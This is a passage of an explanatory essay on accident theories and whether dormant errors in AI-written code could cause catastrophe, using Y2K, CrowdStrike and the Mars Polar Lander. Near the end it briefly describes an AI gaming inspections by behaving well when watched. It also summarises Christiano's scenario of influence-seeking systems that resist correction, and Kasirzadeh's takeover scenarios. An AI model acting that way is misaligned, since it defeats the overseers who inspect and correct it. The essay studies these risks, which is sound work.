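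Larouzee and Le Coze think this vagueness is part of the model's value, because it lets engineers, doctors and regulators discuss an accident using the same picture. They quote the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that what is simple is always wrong and what is not simple is unusable. Their defence is reasonable when the model is used to start a conversation.

That defence is weaker if people use the picture to judge how well protected they are, because the picture has no rule for counting slices. CrowdStrike's automated tests, stress test and earlier updates could be drawn as three slices, but they shared a weakness, so they were effectively one slice against the defect that caused the crash.

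### Reason's own doubts

Reason himself criticised the approach before most of these objections appeared, writing in 1997 that the pendulum "may have swung too far" towards errors remote in time and place from the accident. Other researchers later warned that investigations could turn into a hunt for "latent offenders" when ordinary human error was the main cause. Similarly, an investigator determined to find an old defect in AI-written code might pay too little attention to an AI agent that deleted the wrong files on the morning of the accident.

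In 2006 Reason and two colleagues wrote that the model's academic weakness was that standard scientific methods, such as a crucial experiment, could not refute it. Reason said he had never intended it to meet that scientific standard. In a 2008 book he added that the truth about accidents is mostly unknowable and matters less than practical usefulness.

Hopkins's defence helps to explain why nobody can refute the model. Every accident has necessary causes, and an investigator can draw each one as a hole, so every accident fits the model. By contrast, evidence could refute Reason's claim that accidents become more likely as latent failures accumulate.

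Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that money has also influenced the debate. Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting company whose clients included British Airways and British Petroleum, and other consultants had a reason to promote competing models. These commercial interests may partly explain why the debate has been heated, but they don't show which side is right.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with two properties. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define them as follows:

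- **Interactive complexity** is the potential for unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected interactions between parts, which lead to events that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand.
- **Tight coupling** means that each part has close links to many others, so a change in one quickly affects the rest.

Complexity lets separate failures combine in ways nobody predicted, and tight coupling lets the effects spread before operators understand them. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems with both properties if an accident would be extremely serious.

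He was also sceptical of extra safeguards because they add complexity. In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan partly melted after a piece of zirconium broke off and blocked the coolant. Engineers had installed the piece as an additional safety feature. The AWS outage of October 2025, in which several reliability mechanisms interacted badly, fits this part of the theory well.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two properties but think his conclusion is too pessimistic, because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Engineers can even limit the harm from accidents they didn't predict, as they do by putting lifeboats on ships.

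Perrow and Reason disagree about how much people can know before an accident. Reason expected inspectors to find latent failures in advance, but on Perrow's account inspectors could examine every part and still miss the interaction that causes the accident.

### STAMP

Leveson's own theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when a system does not adequately enforce its "safety constraints", the limits on its behaviour that keep it safe, even if no part has failed. One such constraint is that the power must never be on while somebody can reach a high-voltage source.

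An analysis using STAMP goes roughly like this:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them.
2. They write constraints that rule out those states.
3. They draw the people, organisations and machines that enforce each constraint, showing who can act on what and what information comes back.
4. They look for ways the control could be inadequate, such as a late command, missing information or a controller with a mistaken idea of what is happening.

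Control here includes policies, procedures and shared values as well as direct commands, so the diagram can extend from a valve to the regulator that licensed the plant.

Hopkins sees nothing wrong with STAMP but considers it very similar to Reason's approach, and both do trace accidents back to organisations. Unlike Reason's approach, STAMP gives analysts a procedure to follow before an accident and does not require them to find a broken barrier. But STAMP is hardly easier to refute than the Swiss cheese model, because an investigator can describe any accident afterwards as the violation of some constraint.

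### Drift towards danger

A third theory explains how a safe system can gradually become dangerous through ordinary decisions. Dulac and colleagues take it from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher. People adapt their work to save time and money, and defences tend to weaken under steady pressure to produce more. Eventually a small deviation is enough to cause an accident. Rasmussen thought this process should be predictable, and perhaps controllable, because it results from people looking for more efficient ways to work and is not random.

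*Engineering a Safer World* gives details of the Herald of Free Enterprise accident that fit this account. The first officer normally stayed on deck until the bow doors were closed. But to keep to the schedule, officers commonly returned to the wheelhouse before the ship left its moorings, as happened on the day of the accident. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them. A few years earlier, a sister ship had made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely, which could make the risk seem smaller than it was.

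Drift explains why holes open, which is much of what Dekker found missing from the Swiss cheese model. It might explain, for example, why human review declined at the software company that used AI to double its engineers' output. But many organisations cut corners or simplify procedures and never have an accident, and investigators rarely study them. After a disaster, almost any history of cost savings can look like drift.

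### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's main example of an accident without a failed component is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the landing legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during the descent, as was normal and expected. The software treated the signal as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, which is how its engineers had understood such signals. It therefore shut down the descent engines too early, and the lander crashed.

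The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact. Making either more reliable would not have helped, and neither would a backup computer running the same software.

Perrow's theory fits the accident quite well. The interaction was unexpected, and the coupling was tight because the signal shut down the engines before anyone could intervene. But the accident does not look inevitable, since a requirement to ignore the signal until the lander was close to the ground could have prevented it.

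STAMP fits this accident better. Dulac and colleagues state the constraint that the engines must remain on until the spacecraft reaches the surface. An analyst who started from that constraint would ask what could make the software register a landing too early. That question would at least lead to the right signal, although nobody can be sure that an analysis before launch would have found the problem. Drift adds little here, because this account of the accident doesn't describe any gradual weakening of defences.

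Reason's theory covers the case only if the missing requirement was a latent condition. The gap seems to pass the three-part test. It remained after engineers had finished writing the requirements, it had no visible effect on the way to Mars, and the steps from it to the crash are easy to describe. The gap was in the requirements taken together, not in the legs or the software, each of which met its own requirements.

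Counting every missing requirement as a latent condition could make the term meaningless, because after any accident an investigator can think of a requirement that would have prevented it.

A narrower rule avoids this by counting a missing requirement only if people could have worked it out from what they knew at the time. The lander's missing requirement qualifies because the noise from the legs was expected and the engineers knew how the software would interpret a landing signal. Somebody only had to put the two facts together. A requirement that depended on an unknown property of Mars would not qualify.

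Even with this rule, the term is better for describing a weakness than for counting weaknesses. Reason's first assumption is about the total number of latent failures in a system, but nobody can count them all because nobody can list every requirement that a document ought to contain. His theory also gives engineers no particular reason to compare the legs with the engine software, whereas STAMP does. The Mars Polar Lander case therefore shows where Reason's theory is least helpful, though it doesn't refute the theory.

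### *Unsafe at any AUC*

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published by Kroll, Smart and colleagues in July 2026, is the most recent attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Its title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the car industry, and to "area under the curve" (AUC), a common measure of how well a model performs. The paper argues that a high AUC does not make a system safe, because safety depends on how the model interacts with people, organisations and other technology.

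They draw six lessons from past disasters:

| Lesson | Example from a past disaster | Possible form in AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Treating benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour other goals | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who cannot stop a release |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Trial versions that become infrastructure |
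| People suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on harms |
| Safe components don't make a safe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters and guard models |
| Organisations push responsibility onto operators | Air France flight 447 | Blaming the human who checks the AI's output |

One of their AI examples resembles the Mars Polar Lander case. A healthcare model selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and it could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

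Kroll and colleagues reject the Swiss cheese model in a single clause, as an older model in which "failure is assumed to be random". They don't discuss Reason's papers, and that description doesn't fit his theory as a whole. Reason traced lasting holes to designers and managers, and in much of his work he tried to explain why those holes are not random. Kroll and colleagues also approve of Barry Turner's idea that disasters "incubate" over long periods, which Larouzee and Le Coze think Reason may have adapted into his idea of resident pathogens. Their view therefore has more in common with Reason's than their rejection suggests.

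Its evidence comes only from cases where something went wrong, a weakness it shares with INPO's nuclear figures. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of problems doesn't prove a system safe. They recommend STAMP for AI but leave open whether it will work for systems that learn from examples instead of following written procedures. They also warn that people might assume a system is safe because its STAMP analysis is complete.

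Their discussion of traceability is the most useful part for anyone who inherits AI output. Traceability means being able to follow a system's design and behaviour back to the requirements and decisions behind them. Software tools automatically record which lines changed and when, but developers usually document changes in requirements or goals informally, if at all. An investigator can therefore often find out when an AI system added a rule, but not why.

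### What an investigator would look for

Suppose a town uses AI-written software to control its flood defences. One program closes a gate to keep river water out when the river rises above the town's drains. Another stops the drainage pumps whenever the gate is closed, to protect their motors. During a storm the river rises, the gate closes and the pumps stop. An alarm goes off, but it also goes off during routine maintenance, so operators have ignored it for years. They ignore it again, and the town floods.

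Each theory would direct the investigator to different evidence and suggest a different repair:

| Theory | What to look for | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese model | Which defences failed, how long each had been weak, and whether their weaknesses had a common source | Make the alarm reliable and add a test with the river high |
| Normal accidents | Unplanned links between the programs, and how quickly their effects spread | Separate the pumps from the gate, or add a storage basin to give operators time |
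| STAMP | The constraint that the system violated, who or what was supposed to enforce it, and what information they had | Require one controller to keep the drains below a safe level, with authority over the gate and the pumps |
| Drift | How testing, staffing and responses to alarms had changed, and under what pressures | Restore lapsed checks and change the targets that led people to drop them |

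The theories agree on some of this evidence, and a sensible investigator would use more than one, but they can lead to conflicting recommendations. Someone using the Swiss cheese model might add a third program to check the other two, while Perrow would worry about the new ways three programs could interact.

The three theories also require different records, which the town has to keep before the flood. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model needs the dates of changes and the results of tests, while one looking for drift needs several years of information about how people actually worked. An investigator using STAMP needs the instructions that the town gave the AI system, because those may be the only written requirements either program had.

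## Whether accumulated errors could cause a catastrophe

The argument that dormant errors in AI output could cause a catastrophe is about failures that affect at least a whole country at once. A flooded town can borrow pumps from its neighbours, but if the same storm activated faults in the flood defences, power supply and hospitals of every town in the country, the neighbours would need help too.

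The argument does not require any AI system to have a goal of its own, unlike the better-known arguments about AI and human survival. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, is about highly capable systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The argument from dormant errors has five premises:

1. AI output enters critical systems, such as power grids, hospitals and payment networks, in large quantities.
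2. Some of this output contains defects that ordinary use does not reveal.
3. People and AI systems do not remove these defects as fast as they add them.
4. A shared trigger or a shared weakness can activate many of the defects together.
5. The resulting failure can exceed society's capacity to recover.

### How much depends on each premise

AI systems write a lot of code, but nobody has published how much of it runs in power stations or hospitals. Operators of dangerous equipment have good reason to adopt AI-written code slowly. Quiggin (2005) points out in *The Y2K scare* that engineers have avoided complex software wherever a failure would be intolerable, and that they design equipment to fail safely. The barriers at a level crossing, for example, drop shut when they lose power. AI output can still reach power stations and hospitals indirectly, through a maintenance schedule or a rented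 cloud service, so it is plausible that they depend on some of it.

The best supported premise is that hidden defects exist. People have always left them in software, and researchers have found them in AI-written code and clinical notes. This premise could be true even if AI output were no worse than human work.

The evidence does not show whether AI adds such defects faster than people remove them. But even if the number of defects is steady or falling, they could include another like the single defect that crashed 8 million computers in the CrowdStrike failure.

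More defects would cause more outages, but not necessarily many at the same time. Suppose a country has 10,000 important systems, and each fails for a day about once in ten years. About three will be down on a typical day. If failures become ten times as frequent, the number rises to about 27, and the chance that 1,000 systems fail on the same day by coincidence is still negligible. But one event that activates defects in a tenth of the systems would stop 1,000 at once, even if the number of defects had never risen.

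Accumulation matters more when failures spread. Suppose each failed system brings down 0.3 others on average by triggering their dormant defects. One initial failure then leads to about 1.4 failures in total, or 1/(1 − 0.3). If the number of defects triples and the average rises to 0.9, the total rises to 10. Once the average reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a finite total, and a cascade can continue until no connected systems are left to fail. Real networks are much less uniform, and nobody knows the average for critical infrastructure. But the example shows how a steady increase in defects could do little visible harm for years and then a great deal.

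The argument depends most on its premise about recovery, which also has the least evidence. Without that premise, the argument describes only a very large accident. To cause a catastrophe, a failure has to do damage faster than people can repair it, or destroy what they need to repair it. A city can get through two days without running water on bottled water and tankers. After two months, many people would have left or died, possibly including the engineers who knew how to restart the pumps. Recorded software failures have been much closer to the two-day case.

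### Whether people could correct the errors in time

The most serious objection is that nothing is trying to conceal accidental errors, adapt them or prevent their repair. Once an accident reveals a defect, engineers can study it, fix it and look for copies elsewhere. During the October 2025 outage, for example, AWS switched off the faulty automation even in regions where it had not yet failed.

Operators can sometimes learn of a failure at another site within hours. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, cites a report about an aluminium plant whose control software calculated 366 minus the number of days already counted. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was zero, which the software could not handle. The plant shut down, which damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard the news in time and overrode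 the system by hand.

An AI system with its own aims might learn what inspectors look for and behave well during inspections. Rare defects also tend to survive ordinary testing, but they don't change in response to it.

One reply is that errors may be corrected only after they have caused irreversible harm. In early 2000, a computer at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women because of the year-2000 date problem. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that 150 women received results showing a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome when their risk was high. Four of them gave birth to babies with the condition, and two others decided belatedly to have abortions.

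The program had worked perfectly for the previous decade, according to an article by Thomas in Gulf Times. Staff noticed that the results looked odd but attributed this to a different mix of patients, and a routine audit found the error only after more than four months. Programmers could then correct the software, but the women had already lost the time in which they would have had further tests. The catastrophe argument, however, requires a first failure that does irreversible harm to a whole society, and this case is far from showing that.

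The tools for repair may also depend on the systems that have failed. Suppose a power company's engineers need an AI assistant to diagnose faults and restart the grid, but the assistant runs in a data centre that has lost its power. The assistant would be unavailable until the grid was restarted. The company could avoid this by keeping a copy of the assistant on a computer with its own generator, and by practising without the assistant. But it would have to notice the circular dependence first, and the AWS team's rehearsals had missed a similar weakness in its recovery tools.

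People may also no longer understand what they have to repair. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, had written programs with two-digit years decades earlier. Thomas quotes him telling Congress in 1998 that these programs were very poorly documented and that he would have a "terribly difficult time" working through them. Companies brought programmers out of retirement to help with such code. If an AI system wrote the code, there will be no retired author to bring back, although a newer AI model might well understand the code better than a retired programmer would. But if that model is also unavailable, it can't help, so losing both the tools and the understanding is more dangerous than losing them separately.

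Even when people understand an accident well, they may not fix its cause, as the second DC-10 cargo door failure showed. Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind major disasters were usually well known, and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Reason's partial explanation was that money spent on production has fairly certain results, while feedback about safety is intermittent, often deceptive, and perhaps compelling only after a major accident or a string of incidents.

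The objection is therefore strong when defects lead to a long series of separate accidents, because people can learn from each one, though they sometimes don't. It is weaker when a single event activates many defects at once, since there may be no earlier accident to learn from.

### The year-2000 problem

The year-2000 problem, or Y2K, is the closest thing to a real test of the argument. Programmers in the 1960s commonly stored years as two digits because storage was expensive, and few expected their programs to last until 2000. A program that treated every year as starting with "19" would read "00" as 1900. The defect was widespread and mostly dormant, and its main trigger had a known date.

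Some failures came early. Thomas mentions Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because she was born in "88".

Global estimates of what governments and companies spent on Y2K repairs range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) counts hundreds of reported problems, including delayed Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. It adds that the full extent may never be known because companies and countries had no incentive to report problems. For example, 32 countries reported no incidents to an international centre, although reliable news services had reported many there.

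People still disagree about whether the repairs averted serious harm. Thomas thinks they prevented tens of thousands of failures. Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted and most organisations should have fixed systems only when they failed. Both had taken positions beforehand. Thomas had led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had published sceptical articles in 1999.

The best evidence for Thomas's view comes from tests. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and nobody could get in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10% used dates. Only about 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had a date-related fault, but Kraft would have had to stop any process it could not monitor safely.

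Quiggin's evidence comes mainly from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no significant trouble. Many small businesses that had made no preparations also avoided significant trouble. The Senate committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that other countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than observers realised, and had benefited from the experience of countries that started earlier. Many organisations had also set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

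The market research company IDC estimated the waste at $70 billion worldwide, a much more modest claim than Quiggin's. In Barton's *New Zealand Herald* article, Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, replied that IDC had drawn its conclusion from countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology. This may be true of Vietnam, but Quiggin calls the same explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere.

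Quiggin also argued that the answer was clear before the date arrived. Consultants had predicted that 35% of failures would occur in 1999. Since no critical system had reportedly failed that year, his best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs. This is too confident, because if the expected number in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. The same proportions would imply five or six critical failures in 2000, though that many would have been very unlikely to end civilisation.

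No one has properly evaluated the spending. A House subcommittee concluded that the federal government's $8 billion was not wasted, partly because private companies had also spent heavily (Computerworld, *Congress*, 2000). Private spending is weak evidence for this, since companies and governments had heard the same warnings.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because even Quiggin would have repaired a few critical systems in advance. The repairs probably prevented many failures, some of them serious, but the worst predictions would probably have been wrong even without most of the spending. Experts had expected 2–3% of chips embedded in equipment to fail, but by late 1999 tests suggested that 0.001% would, at least 2,000 times fewer.

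Unknown defects in AI output would be harder to deal with in some ways than the Y2K bug. Before 2000, engineers knew what to look for and could test for it by turning a clock forward. Companies had a deadline that justified the cost, and many had extra staff on duty at midnight. Quiggin notes that a manager who recommended full repairs in 1999 risked little, because people would credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while a manager who recommended waiting risked the blame for any failure. But few people will blame a manager for not having looked for an unknown defect, so organisations may well spend too little on finding such defects.

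In other ways, unknown defects are less dangerous. Without a common date to trigger them, most would fail at different times, and repair teams could deal with them one after another. Even Y2K failures were more spread out than people feared, because many accounting systems entered fiscal year 2000 during 1999, and midnight came to New Zealand many hours before New York.

The worst combination is an unknown defect and a trigger that reaches every copy at once, as in the CrowdStrike failure. Thomas treats Y2K as a warning that a single event might cause millions of independent systems to fail, and that event need not be a date.

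Y2K repairs also left new dormant defects. Thomas describes start-up software for personal computers that reads the years 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079 and 80 to 99 as 1980 to 1999, which works until 2080. *Y2K*, an online essay by a specialist in software maintenance, says many companies used fixes that only postponed the problem by 20 years.

### Christiano and Kasirzadeh on gradual failure

Two well-known accounts of AI catastrophe also involve gradual change followed by sudden collapse, but both depend mainly on mechanisms other than accumulated errors. One is *What failure looks like* (2019), a two-part essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

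In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at achieving what they can measure than what they want. A police force, for example, might reduce reported crimes by suppressing complaints. Companies, governments and investors see their figures improve while people gradually lose control of what the figures were supposed to represent.

Like a dormant error, this problem can go unnoticed for a long time. But it is caused by constant pressure towards the wrong target, and correcting one measure leaves that pressure in place. Christiano expects the systems themselves to eventually oppose large-scale attempts to fix it, so the objection that errors do not resist repair doesn't apply. In the comment *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, a reader also rejects the idea that this part of the essay is about passive tools.

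In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence and behave well while it is useful to them. Eventually society becomes so dependent on automation that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes a few automated systems to fail. These failures make conditions less like those the other systems were trained in, so more of them fail.

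This cascade resembles the argument from dormant errors and could happen without any influence-seeking. But Christiano sees it as different from an ordinary accident mainly because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them. In his account, the systems' goals therefore help to explain why people do not recover, which is the hardest part to explain with dormant errors alone.

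Christiano also argues that if people become good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them about a large one. Society could then be less prepared than if it had suffered a few bad accidents. This applies even to errors that don't serve an AI's goals.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) defends a hypothesis that sounds closer to the argument from dormant errors. The paper contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI system, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Some of the paper's brief examples are close to dormant errors, such as a bug in one AI model that causes failures in the systems that depend on it.

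However, the paper's main scenario relies mostly on deliberate misuse and social change. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs by 2040, governments use AI for mass surveillance, and fabricated news has made rational public debate almost impossible. Attackers then use AI to black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars. Previously minor errors in AI systems get worse during the crisis and spread the damage to healthcare and communications, but they do not start the crisis. Most of the other harms are visible for years beforehand, so they aren't latent in Reason's sense.

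Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect trouble to spread quickly, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since help can arrive through the same connections. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet tell whether society is approaching one, and proposes simulations and monitoring as future work.

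In a broader criticism, Kroll and colleagues (2026) reject questions about the risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and about hypothetical future inventions, because these can distract people from how risk arises in real systems. This criticism applies more to Christiano's influence-seekers than to dormant errors, which already exist in systems that engineers can examine. But if Kroll and colleagues are right that organisations usually knew about the hazards behind past disasters, acting on existing warnings may prevent more harm than searching for unknown defects.

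### Evidence at three levels of harm

"Catastrophe" can refer to very different amounts of damage, and evidence about a small failure does not automatically apply to a larger one.

| Level | Meaning | Evidence that dormant errors can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Costly outage | Services stop for hours or days and then recover | Strong: AWS, CrowdStrike and Knight Capital |
| Disaster in one sector | Many deaths or lasting damage in one industry or public service, while the rest of society can help | Partial: some fatal accidents and one financial crisis, usually with other major causes |
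| Global catastrophe | Damage across many countries and sectors that people cannot repair for decades, if ever | No known case, only scenarios and analogies |

The evidence on outages is about dormant errors in general. None of these three defects is known to have come from an AI system, though AI output could fail in the same way.

The evidence for a disaster in one sector is less direct. Kroll and colleagues discuss the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that caused several deaths and injuries in the 1980s. People ignored or discounted the incidents because of overconfidence in the machine's design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators. The case shows that errors in one product can keep harming people after the first warnings, but the machine harmed far fewer people than a disaster across a whole health service would.

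The financial crisis of 2008 was large enough to count as a catastrophe, and Kroll and colleagues attribute it partly to new financial technology that gave people a reason and a means to underrate and hide risk. Many institutions therefore had a weakness that was hard to see until the crisis. But because people had incentives to underrate and hide the risk, the crisis is a poor example of errors that accumulated by accident. A closer analogy would be thousands of hospitals whose prescribing software omitted the same drug interaction, which harmed no one until a shortage forced them all to switch to that drug. Nobody has documented such a case with AI output.

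Even a severe disaster in one sector is weak evidence that accumulated errors could cause a global catastrophe, because recovery usually depends on outside help. When banks fail, power stations still work, and engineers from one country can restart another country's grid. A global catastrophe would require failures in several sectors that block one another's repair, in enough countries that little help could come from abroad.

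Governments could investigate part of this without waiting for a disaster. They could ask hospitals, water companies and grid operators to work for a day without their usual software and AI tools, and record which tasks they could still do and what they needed from one another. If the water company needs electricity within 12 hours but the grid operator needs three days to restart by hand, the water supply could fail before power returns, a risk that counting software defects would not reveal.
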